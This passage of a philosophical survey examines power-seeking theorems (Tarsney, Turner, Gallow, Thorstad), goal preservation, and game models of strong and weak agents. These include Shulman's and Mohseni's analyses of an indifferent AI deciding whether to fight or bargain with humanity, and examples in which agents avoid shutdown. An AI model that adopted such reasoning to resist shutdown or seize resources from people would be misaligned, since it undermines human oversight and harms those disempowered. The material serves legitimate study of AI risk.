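Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence. Suppose we have some way of ranking the positions an agent could be in, and a random agent must choose between two of them. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. These claims must hold for every random draw that meets his conditions. He then tests four ways of saying that position A gives more power than position B:

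| What makes A more powerful than B | Highest grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery in B, and more | Strict |
| B's lotteries all lie in the interior of A's | Absolute |
| A offers every lottery in B, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| B's lotteries all lie in the interior of A's once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

The clinic example shows why the simplest definition gives strict but not absolute convergence. An agent that most wants a clinic can build one from either position, so it has no reason to prefer the strong one. If the utilities of the three outcomes are independent and uniform, about 27% of random agents would do better in the strong position, and the rest would do equally well in either. If the indifferent agents toss a coin, about 63% of all agents choose the strong position. No agent does worse there, because it can choose any outcome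 available in the weak one.

To prove the general result, Tarsney considers a lottery that A offers and B doesn't. Some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in B, and still does if its utilities change slightly. A randomly drawn agent therefore has some chance of strictly preferring A and no chance of strictly preferring B.

Absolute convergence requires position A to extend position B in every direction. Suppose that an agent in position B can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the other two. In position A, it can give any one of them 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the other two. Every agent that is not indifferent between all three outcomes prefers A. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may come close to giving this kind of advantage, although the assumption that they help with every possible end is somewhat idealised.

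The definitions that allow relabelling compare positions that lead to different outcomes, as in the example with *k* outcomes on the right. But having more lotteries in this sense does not always make a position more attractive. In one of Tarsney's cases, going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, in the same order, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels X and Y, going down offers the same lottery as going up, plus another. Yet an agent that prefers X to Y goes up and one that prefers Y to X goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

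These results support some of the claims about particular means. A dead agent can do nothing, so only one lottery is available to it. If it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as death. Free information likewise never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can ignore what it learns, as in Good's theorem. But real agents usually have to give something up for information or safety, and then each position may offer lotteries that the other lacks.

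### Positions that power cannot rank

One might hope for a single measure of power that could rank every pair of positions. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be convergent, even weakly, unless we know more about how agents get their utilities. His proof compares a position in which the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, with one in which it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the expected utilities are:

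| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each kind of agent is. Without knowing that, we can't say which position gives more power, if power is supposed to predict what agents will do.

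The difficulty matters less for agents that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can have a higher expected utility for any agent. Nearly absolute power is almost as good, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of reaching such a position. It may predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where even the most powerful cannot get close to absolute power and seeking power is very risky. People who seek power there may also have to give up a quiet private life, which some would prefer.

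### Theorems about resources and rewards

Earlier theorems make more specific assumptions. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divide the world into regions. The agent allocates resources among them, and rules determine how each region changes and how resources used at one time produce more later. An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region generally does best to extract resources from it, provided the agent gains more than it uses up and can use the resources elsewhere. The condition about using up resources is important for weak agents, because one that must burn two units of fuel to collect one should leave the region alone.

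Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The agent counts later rewards for less than earlier ones, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. They define the power of a state *s* as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state, V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can get by acting optimally from that state, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still affect, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

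Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their results with one of their own examples. An agent can shut itself down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can't leave a room once it has entered, but it can move between two further states inside. In the right-hand room it can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left-hand room it can stay in only one of them, and each time it visits the other it must leave that state before it can return to it.

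Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average reward of a single state. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. If γ is close to 1, the left-hand room has a power of about 0.58, because an agent that prefers the state it cannot stay in can spend only half its time there.

Turner and colleagues consider what happens when the same rewards are assigned to different states, and they do not require the rewards to be uniform. If one state's possible futures include a copy of another's, after some state labels are swapped, then at least as many of these assignments give the first state more power than the second as give it less. They prove a similar result about which moves are optimal. In the example, most assignments favour entering a room over shutting down, since an agent that has shut down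 can never go anywhere else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about later rewards will also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### Random desires and complete plans

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses similar methods but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. He assumes that how much she wants one outcome is independent of how much she wants another, that all outcomes are equally desirable on average, and that a desire is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it. Under these assumptions, Sia is just as likely to prefer any one act to another as the reverse. If she has three acts to choose from, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

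This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a random agent turned right with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). "Turn right" is the first step of *k* plans. Sia is no more likely to prefer any one of these plans to turning left than to prefer turning left, but her favourite is more likely to be among the *k* plans than to be turning left. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends once she takes one. With 100 prizes and independent, identically distributed desires, she has a 99% chance of preferring one of the later prizes and so of waiting on the first day.

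Gallow therefore accepts that random desires favour choices that allow more choices later, but he distinguishes this from a tendency to seek safety. Suppose Sia can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things equal, she is more likely to begin by playing roulette, because more of her possible plans start that way.

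Gallow also finds that Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome can be very good or very bad by her standards, whereas a lottery over many outcomes is usually close to average. When she has several acts to choose from, the predictable one is therefore more likely to be best, and also more likely to be worst. Gallow measures predictability by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. This is about 0.99 for the weak agent's campaign, which is almost certain to fail, and 0.72 for the strong agent's, so leaving less to chance is not the same as having more power.

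An online commenter objected that Gallow's result about pairs of plans is irrelevant to instrumental convergence. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another first improves Sia's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Sia may be equally likely to prefer either plan, but nearly all the best plans might still begin with better technology. Gallow had said of an earlier version of this example that more plans might begin by improving technology, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be stronger. The commenter then suggested removing both effects by making everything predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

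Whether better technology is then the best choice depends on what Sia can care about. If she cares only about the final state of the world, larger changes may let her reach more of the states she might want. But Gallow also allows her to care about how she gets there, since a real agent calculating the digits of pi might not want to take time away from its calculations. If outcomes include the route, two branches never lead to the same outcomes, so one branch can never offer every lottery in the other, and Tarsney's stronger results no longer apply.

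### What would help and what agents will pursue

Even if power would help most agents, they may not try to get it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. In both his 2026 paper and the earlier *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad similarly separates the claim that certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Bostrom's thesis infers the second claim from the first.

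Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals. More money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He adds that people who argue that AI threatens humanity's existence need the much stronger claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world, and expecting to fail isn't the only reason most people don't want to.

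A theorem about expected utility could account for such scruples by treating "money from robbery" and "money from work" as different outcomes, but it would then no longer show that agents will pursue money by any available means. Tarsney agrees that if agents can have arbitrarily strong aversions to particular actions, no goal is absolutely convergent. He thinks weaker forms of convergence might still hold, because an agent whose preferences we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as to be averse to it.

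Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' results depend too much on how we count states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there over entering either room. We might object that a sensible agent would see little difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another, but then we are accepting that the number of states is not what matters.

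The same problem affects the example with *k* outcomes on the right. If those outcomes are 99 almost identical versions of one outcome, their utilities are unlikely to be independent. An agent that dislikes one version probably dislikes them all, so its chance of turning right may be close to 1/2, not 0.99. The theorems remain true, but anyone applying them must decide which differences between outcomes an agent is likely to care about. The consistency conditions face the same difficulty in Sen's example of the polite guest.

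Thorstad's third objection is to treating an agent's values as a random draw. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would give him a reason to rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had the swapped values. Nor does adding blackmail and murder to his options make him more likely to commit a crime, even though most ways of reassigning his values would then favour committing one. His upbringing and capacity for moral learning made some values much more likely than others. Tarsney's theorems are compatible with this point, since he doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI agents will be random or close to it. The theorems describe what follows if we know nothing about an agent's values, though we usually know something about them.

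### Whether a rational agent can drop its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom also expected agents to protect their own final goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* summarises the usual view that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function would never knowingly change it. Gallow finds some support for this. In his example, an agent that keeps its desires can choose between two outcomes, while one that changes them will get a third, predictable outcome. Keeping its desires gives the agent access to two of the three outcomes, so if the desires are independent and identically distributed, it keeps them with probability 2/3.

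Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires agents to take suitable means to the goals they have, but not to preserve those goals. For example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She never failed to take the means to a goal she had, because nobody had offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

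A critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. This will take her two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. It doesn't matter whether the wall later counts as a failure, because instrumental irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means to a goal one has.

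In the online discussion, Southan accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claimed only that abandoning the goal is not instrumentally irrational. An agent could evaluate the future by its present goal and still conclude that failing to achieve that goal won't matter once the agent no longer has it.

The disagreement partly depends on what a goal is. If Marian has only adopted the project of painting the wall, she may be free to drop it, just as Kant's principle lets people avoid having to take the means to an end by giving up the end. But if she prefers a future with a blue wall to one without, not pressing the button leads to a worse outcome by her present values. Under expected utility theory, she should press it unless that requires giving up something she values more. This wouldn't follow if she valued only achieving whatever goals she had at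 the time, but that is different from valuing a blue wall. Southan and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing for goals than for values.

Marian's capability also affects whether the button is worth pressing. Suppose a blue wall is worth 100 points to her and pressing the button uses up 5. She should press it only if pressing it raises her chance of finishing by more than 0.05. A weak painter who would have only a 0.01 chance of finishing even if she pressed it should let the goal lapse, although she values the blue wall as much as a strong painter does.

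### What power is worth to a weak agent

Tarsney says it would be most interesting to know how likely a random agent is to seek power when it may well fail and has something to lose. Some simple assumptions give an answer. Suppose an agent will get one particular outcome if it does nothing. It could try to reach a position from which it could choose any of 99 other outcomes instead, and its utilities for all 100 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Trying uses up 0.05 points of utility whether or not it succeeds, and if it fails, it gets its original outcome. Let *q* be its chance of success, *D* the utility of its original outcome, and *M* the utility of the best of the other 99. The agent should try if

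q × (M − D) > 0.05.

| Chance of success, q | Smallest gain that makes trying worthwhile | Share of random agents that should try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 0.6 | 0.083 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.05 or less | 1 or more | 0% |

Most random agents should seek power if they have the strong agent's 0.6 chance, but none should seek it by this route if they have the weak agent's 0.01 chance, because even a gain of a full point would add only 0.01 to an agent's expected utility. Yet 99% of the weak agents would be better off if someone simply gave them the same position.

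The calculation assumes that trying to gain power is equally undesirable for every agent. Gallow would object that how undesirable it is depends on the agent's desires. An agent that enjoys the struggle for power might try even when it expects to fail, while one that hates conflict might not try even when success is certain. A failed attempt could also leave the agent worse off, which would reduce the number of agents that should try.

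A weak agent may still have good reason to seek smaller amounts of power. If trying used only 0.001 points, 89% of random agents with a 0.01 chance of success should try. Since the first few extra options add the most on average, learning to read or saving for bus fare may be worth more to someone with few options than to someone with many. An agent should seek more power when the expected gain exceeds what it must give up. By that standard, a strong agent may have reason to try to control a whole region, while a weak agent with the same values may have reason to save for bus fare instead. The theorems do not support a universal duty to seek as much power as possible.

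## Game models of strong and weak agents

How much power an agent should seek also depends on the agents it deals with. Someone whose neighbours could ruin her has a reason to keep agreements with them even if she doesn't care about their welfare. If reasons like this are the only ones that make cooperation and fairness rational, they may apply only between agents of roughly equal power, leaving the strong free to exploit the weak.

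### Near-equal power

In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes starts from the premise that people are nearly equal. Some are stronger than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks minds are more equal still, because good judgement comes from experience, which everyone gets at the same rate. He adds that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution.

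Hobbes argues that equality is a cause of war. People with similar abilities have similar hopes, so two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. Even those who would be content with little must try to dominate others, since some people enjoy conquest and would otherwise eventually overpower them. Power becomes a common instrumental goal because other people are dangerous. But equality also gives everyone a reason to make peace, because nobody is strong enough to be safe. Hobbes thinks fear of death is one of the passions that incline people to peace, and someone whom nobody could hurt would fear death much less.

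In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures living among us that are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He says we should treat them gently out of humanity, but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no property. He thinks rules of justice bind people only where the rules are useful. For example, nobody would have thought of property if nature gave everyone all they wanted, and after a shipwreck people may grab whatever will save them. Rules protecting the weak creatures would be similarly useless, because breaking them would never cause the strong any trouble.

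Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that these creatures are rational enough to obey, give up possessions and resent their inferior status. So if Hume is right, being rational neither entitles an agent to justice nor commits it to treating all other rational agents justly.

Hume says that humans are plainly in this position of power over animals. He says that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position and to abandon even humane restraint. In many nations, he says, men deny women all property and are strong enough to keep doing so if they stay united, but women can usually break up the alliance. Who counts as too weak to matter therefore depends partly on who cooperates with whom, as with Hobbes's plotters.

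### Three games

The idea of an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, makes these claims easier to test. In one example, two agents can share a valley or fight over it. Winning is worth 100 to either agent, losing is worth 0 and sharing is worth 30. A fight starts if either attacks. An agent whose chance of winning is *p* gets 100*p* on average from a fight, so it should attack only if *p* is above 0.3.

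A fight may ruin both agents, so their chances of winning can add up to less than 1. If they are equally strong and each has a 0.25 chance, attacking is worth 25 to each and sharing is an equilibrium. If one has a 0.6 chance and the other 0.01, attacking is worth 60 to the strong agent and 1 to the weak one, so the strong agent should attack, although the weak one would much rather share. But if every fight had a winner, one agent would always have at least an even chance and should attack. Equal strength therefore favours peace in this game only when fighting is destructive enough.

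The weak agent might be able to avoid a fight by giving the strong agent enough of the valley's value. Suppose the agents can divide the shared valley's total value of 60 as they like. A strong agent with a 0.5 chance of winning would accept anything above 50, which leaves up to 10 for the weak agent. If the strong agent's chance were 0.6, the weak agent would have to give up everything.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applies this kind of comparison to AI systems that are indifferent to people. He argues that a system that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of doing so, is less dangerous than the analysis of very powerful systems suggests. It is less likely to win, so it also has less reason to fight. If nobody can build reliably safe systems, he suggests building ones whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and credibly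 committing to make cooperation nearly as good for them as successful aggression. In the valley, raising the value of sharing from 30 to 70 would raise the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, and the agent with a 0.6 chance should then share. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of resource use, in *Formalizing convergent instrumental goals*, leads to a similar prediction, because its agents trade only while trade gains them more than taking resources by force or other means.

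Agents that meet repeatedly have another reason to cooperate. In each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, let both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The game has no fixed end, and both players have a discount factor of δ per round. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

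3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Sufficiently patient players can therefore sustain cooperation, though they don't have to, since constant defection is also an equilibrium.

Now suppose the weak player cannot retaliate, and the strong one keeps getting 5 in every round after it defects. Defecting is then worth 5/(1 − δ), which is more than 3/(1 − δ) for any discount factor. Patience makes no difference, because the future holds no punishment. Between these extremes, let *r* be what the strong player gets in each round after its first defection. It should cooperate only if δ is at least 2/(5 − *r*):

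| Strong player's payoff per round after its first defection | Smallest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 or more | None |

To sustain cooperation, the weak player must be able to push its partner's payoff below 3 and notice when the partner has defected, but it doesn't need to be as strong as its partner. If it can retaliate fully but notices each defection only with probability *q*, and keeps cooperating when it misses one, the discount factor must be at least 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.8 for a player that notices a quarter of defections.

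In a bargaining game, weakness can lead to a worse deal instead of open exploitation. Two agents can divide 10 units if they agree, and each gets a fallback if they do not. John Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If the strong agent gets *x* and the fallbacks are *a* and *b*, it maximises

(x − a)(10 − x − b), so x = (10 + a − b)/2.

With fallbacks of 0 and 0, each agent gets 5. With fallbacks of 6 and 0, the strong agent gets 8 and the weak one 2. Each gains 2 over its fallback, so the solution treats the agents alike but takes the difference in their fallbacks as given.

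These divisions are also equilibria of a game in which each agent writes down the share it demands, and both get their fallbacks if the demands add up to more than 10. When both fallbacks are 0, any division of the 10 units is an equilibrium. When the strong agent's fallback is 6, an equal division is not one, because the strong agent could refuse and get 6 instead of 5. Nash's solution selects 8 and 2 from the equilibria that remain. So the concept of equilibrium applies to all three games, and a weak agent that rose to the strong position should do what the strong agent does now. The games fit the view that agents share norms of choice, but they don't support the view that every agent should cooperate or divide things equally.

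The payoffs leave out any concern the agents have for each other. If the strong player in the repeated game valued each point its partner got at more than two-thirds of one of its own points, it would cooperate even if the partner could never retaliate.

### What the weak can withhold

An agreement can benefit both agents and still leave the weak one worse off than if they had never met. Suppose each agent can produce 3 units alone, and together they can produce 10 and split the gain from cooperating equally. If each would keep its 3 units when bargaining failed, they would get 5 each. But if the strong agent could then seize the weak one's 3 units, it would have 6 without an agreement and the weak agent would have none, so the weak agent would get only 2 from an agreement.

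Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses this distinction to criticise the hope that people and advanced AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if they have enough leverage, either because the AI needs what they supply or because they can harm it. For example, if the AI can produce 90% of its output without people, and they could destroy another 5% if bargaining failed, it will leave them at most 15% of the resources. If they need 20% to be as well off as before, no agreement will give them that much.

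People lose the leverage they get from being needed only as the AI becomes more independent, not merely more productive. Doubling the AI's output doubles both what it gains from their help and what it could produce without them. Greater productivity does weaken their threats, because a more productive AI can more easily absorb a given amount of damage. Mohseni concludes that once people have no leverage, only the AI's concern for them can keep them above their earlier position. He accepts that if the AI wants nothing they have, they may still lose nothing when bargaining fails.

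Weak agents may be able to keep their leverage by acting together. Mohseni finds that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only its fallback, however much the AI depends on the supply. A coalition that controlled the whole supply could demand more. A partner that is losing leverage may also prefer to act while it still can, because an agent whose fallback will rise from 0 to 6 next year cannot credibly promise to keep dividing the units equally.

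### Morality as a bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from bargaining between people who take no interest in one another's welfare. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* summarises, goes roughly like this:

1. People can gain by cooperating, but each can often gain more by cheating.
2. People who are disposed to keep agreements with others of the same kind can gain one another's trust, and so do better than cheats.
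3. So it is rational to become a *constrained maximiser*, who keeps fair agreements with others who do the same.
4. Fair agreements start from a position in which nobody has bettered himself by making others worse off.
5. From there, rational bargainers choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

A relative concession is the share of an agent's greatest possible gain that it gives up. With fallbacks of 6 and 0, each agent could gain at most 4 units. When they take 8 and 2, each gives up half of that gain, and under any other division one of them would give up more. Gauthier's rule therefore gives the same result as Nash's here. But step 4 removes any advantage gained by force. If the strong agent would seize 3 of its 6 units from the weak one, the fallbacks are reset to 3 and 3, and each agent gets 5. If the strong agent could produce all 6 units through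 its own talent, it keeps its advantage and the division stays at 8 and 2.

Gauthier later stopped describing the problem as bargaining. In 2013 he proposed that rational cooperators choose the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. In this example, that outcome is again 8 and 2, since each agent gets half of what it could gain.

Step 3 has its own difficulty, which Duncan MacIntosh describes in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. Once a player's visible intention to cooperate has persuaded someone else to cooperate first, the most advantageous disposition for her to have is one to defect. Other players can foresee this, so they will not cooperate in the first place. MacIntosh's solution is that the player should change what she cares about. A prisoner in the original dilemma should come to care more about keeping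 promises than about a short prison sentence, so that keeping her promise serves her new aims.

If this is right, capability can affect which values are rational, as well as which goals are. Someone who needs partners, and whose partners can see what she is like, has reason to start caring about keeping promises, while someone who began with the same values but can take what she wants does not. MacIntosh expects many philosophers to call such a change in values bad faith, though he argues that their view leads to contradictions. His proposal also requires that agents can change their aims when it suits them, but people have only limited control over what they care about.

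Threats matter more to a weak agent, which may have little else to bargain with. Gauthier earlier held that an agent could rationally threaten retaliation that would hurt the agent itself, as long as making the threat was likely to benefit it. By 1994 he thought it irrational to form an intention if carrying it out would leave the agent worse off than never having formed it. That change would deprive some weak agents of their only leverage. The change doesn't affect retaliation in the repeated game above, because a player facing constant defection gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

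### Those with nothing to offer

The most serious objection to Gauthier concerns people who cannot contribute anything. If the strong agent can get all 10 units alone, the weak one has nothing to bargain with, and no division would make both better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on this kind of view it is irrational to treat truly powerless people as equals. Severely disabled people, the global poor and animals may fall outside justice. Gewirth's argument for rights would protect any of them who act with a purpose, but it relies on the disputed claim that needing something gives an agent a right to it.

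Defenders have tried to include such people. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute, or could with suitable help, and that a mutually advantageous insurance scheme could provide care for the rest. But people who know they are healthy have little reason to pay the same premiums as people who are already disabled. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that people who depend on care contribute by trusting their carers, since trust makes cooperation easier for everyone. Andrew Cohen considers how some people's bargains could protect others. For example, Bob could refuse to deal with Jane unless she agrees to treat his dog as having moral standing. The dog's protection then depends on Bob still caring about it and having something Jane wants.

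In *Strategic Justice*, Peter Vanderschraaf presents a model in which helping vulnerable people can be a stable convention. To illustrate, if each strong agent loses 1 point a year by helping, and the others refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't help, then helping is rational for an agent that would lose more than 1 point a year without the trade. But in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Robert Sugden argues that Vanderschraaf's convention is not mutually advantageous, and that on Hume's theory it creates duties of humanity, not of justice. In the example, the strong agents would all be better off if they kept trading but stopped helping.

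*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that such theories *cannot* protect the vulnerable from the objection that they do not *guarantee* protection. One model in which such a theory protects the vulnerable is enough to answer the first objection, but whether any actual society protects its weakest members would still depend on which convention it happened to have.

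### Agents who reason alike

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld gives a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on reciprocity or fear of retaliation. He adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. A person who cooperates gives each of the other 19 people $2, and a person who defects gets $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, but whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by defecting.

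The players also know that they think alike. A player who cooperates therefore has evidence that the others will cooperate too. If the probability that each of the others cooperates is higher by *r* when she cooperates than when she defects, she can expect 38*r* dollars more from them by cooperating, but she gives up $5. She should cooperate if *r* is above about 0.13. Hofstadter calls this reasoning *superrationality*. Someone who thinks that only the effects of a choice matter would still defect, since her choice does not affect what the others do.

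Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe, or many universes, so large that it contains many agents who reason as we do but will never meet us. Suppose an agent wants only to reduce suffering, and little suffering is left nearby. It could reduce suffering a little more, or do a great deal for what distant agents care about, such as art and science. If it takes their values into account, that is evidence that they will do the same for its values. Oesterheld argues that, to get the full benefit, all such agents should promote the same weighted sum of their values, with weights that give each agent the same gain from the compromise.

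Superrational cooperation looks like the most promising way for strong and weak agents to end up with a common aim. Oesterheld thinks a superrational agent should help others who cannot help it in return, because its choice may correlate with the choices of agents who can help it but whom it cannot help. Even a very strong agent is powerless in most of a vast universe. But the argument works only if choosing to help weaker agents is evidence that stronger agents elsewhere will do the same. Identical reasoning does not guarantee this, since a strong agent and a weak one could both conclude that one should exploit others when strong and submit when weak. An agent that knew it was the strongest everywhere would also have nothing to gain. Oesterheld also holds that the benefit comes only from helping other superrational cooperators, which would leave out most animals.

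Setting the weights is harder when agents differ in power. Suppose a strong agent has 10 units of resources and a weak agent in another region has 1. An agent that spends a unit on its own values produces 1 point by its own standards. If it spends the unit on the other agent's values instead, it produces 3 points by the other agent's standards, because those values have been neglected in its region.

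| Policy | Strong agent's total | Weak agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Each promotes its own values | 10 | 1 |
| Both gain equally | 12 | 3 |
| Both values have equal weight | 3 | 30 |

For both to gain equally, each agent must spend one unit on the other's values. This maximises a weighted sum only if the strong agent's values count three times as much as the weak one's. With equal weights, all 11 units would go where they produce the most points, but the strong agent would end up with less than it would have without the compromise. The rule of equal gains thus gives more weight to the agent that starts with more, much as Nash's solution does. It also requires a common scale for the two agents' values, and Oesterheld acknowledges that such comparisons are difficult.

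An agent that didn't know which position it would occupy would prefer equal weights, which give an average of 16.5 points, compared with 7.5 under equal gains and 5.5 with no compromise. Oesterheld favours *updateless* reasoning, which roughly means following the policy that would have seemed best before learning certain facts. If those facts include the agent's own power, equal weights look much better. But the strong agent already knows it is strong, and it needs a reason to give up 7 points because of a choice it would have made without knowing that.

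Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choices. Even where superrationality applies, agents adopt the weighted sum as a policy for getting more of what they already value. Shulman's pleasure-maximising and suffering-maximising agents may gain nothing from a compromise, however similarly they reason.

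## Experiments on scarcity and the dispute over what they show about rationality

Game models usually assume that strong and weak agents reason equally well, but real people may reason differently when they have too little of something they need. Some psychologists think that a shortage of money uses up attention that people need for other decisions. The philosopher Jennifer Morton has argued that rich and poor people should follow different norms of choice. But other researchers have failed to reproduce the results of several scarcity experiments, and they can explain some of the remaining results without supposing scarcity changes how people think.

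### Money worries and test scores

In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues argue that people who are short of money think less well because money problems keep distracting them, not because of any lasting trait. The researchers tested shoppers at a mall in New Jersey and sugarcane farmers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu.

The shoppers read about four financial problems, such as a car that needed repairs. The repairs cost $150 for some shoppers and $1,500 for others. While considering what to do, they took two tests. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Psychologists use it to measure how well people solve unfamiliar problems. The other measured cognitive control by requiring people to respond quickly, often against their first impulse.

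Mani and colleagues adjusted income for household size and counted the lower half of shoppers as poor. When the problems were cheap to solve, poor and rich shoppers did about equally well on both tests. When the problems were expensive, the poor did much worse, while the rich did as well as before. The effects were large, around 0.9 standard deviations, which Mani and colleagues compare to losing a night's sleep or to about 13 IQ points.

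This first experiment had 101 participants. Large numbers alone don't seem to have caused the effect, because it disappeared when the same numbers appeared in questions that had nothing to do with money. It returned when 100 shoppers earned $0.25 for each correct answer, and again when 96 shoppers dealt with each problem before starting the tests. But the three experiments that found this effect were small. In each, the expensive problems affected the poor more than the rich on Raven's test, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04), so the true effect may be much smaller. Few of the shoppers were very poor. The median household income was about $70,000 and the lowest about $20,000.

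Mani and colleagues tested 464 sugarcane farmers from 54 villages before and after the harvest. The farmers receive their sugarcane income once a year, so the same person is poor before the harvest and better off after it. To measure cognitive control, they used a version of the Stroop test in which a farmer might see "5 5 5" and have to answer "three", the number of digits, instead of "five".

| Average for the farmers | Before harvest | After harvest |
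|---|---|---|
| Had recently pawned belongings | 78% | 4% |
| Had a loan | 99% | 13% |
| Raven's items correct, out of 10 | 4.35 | 5.45 |
| Time taken on the Stroop test | 146 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Errors on the Stroop test, in 75 trials | 5.93 | 5.16 |

Several other explanations seem unlikely. Sugar mills stagger the harvest over several months, so the time of year can't account for the results. Hard physical work probably can't either, since 316 of the farmers took the first tests after cutting their cane but before receiving any money, and they improved about as much as the others. To check whether practice helped, Mani and colleagues tested another 100 farmers for the first time after the harvest. These farmers did about as well on Raven's test and were about as quick on the Stroop test as those being retested, although practice may explain some of the fall in errors. In a smaller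 study the previous year, farmers spent about as much on food before the harvest as after it. They were more stressed before it, but differences in heart rate and blood pressure did not account for their Stroop results.

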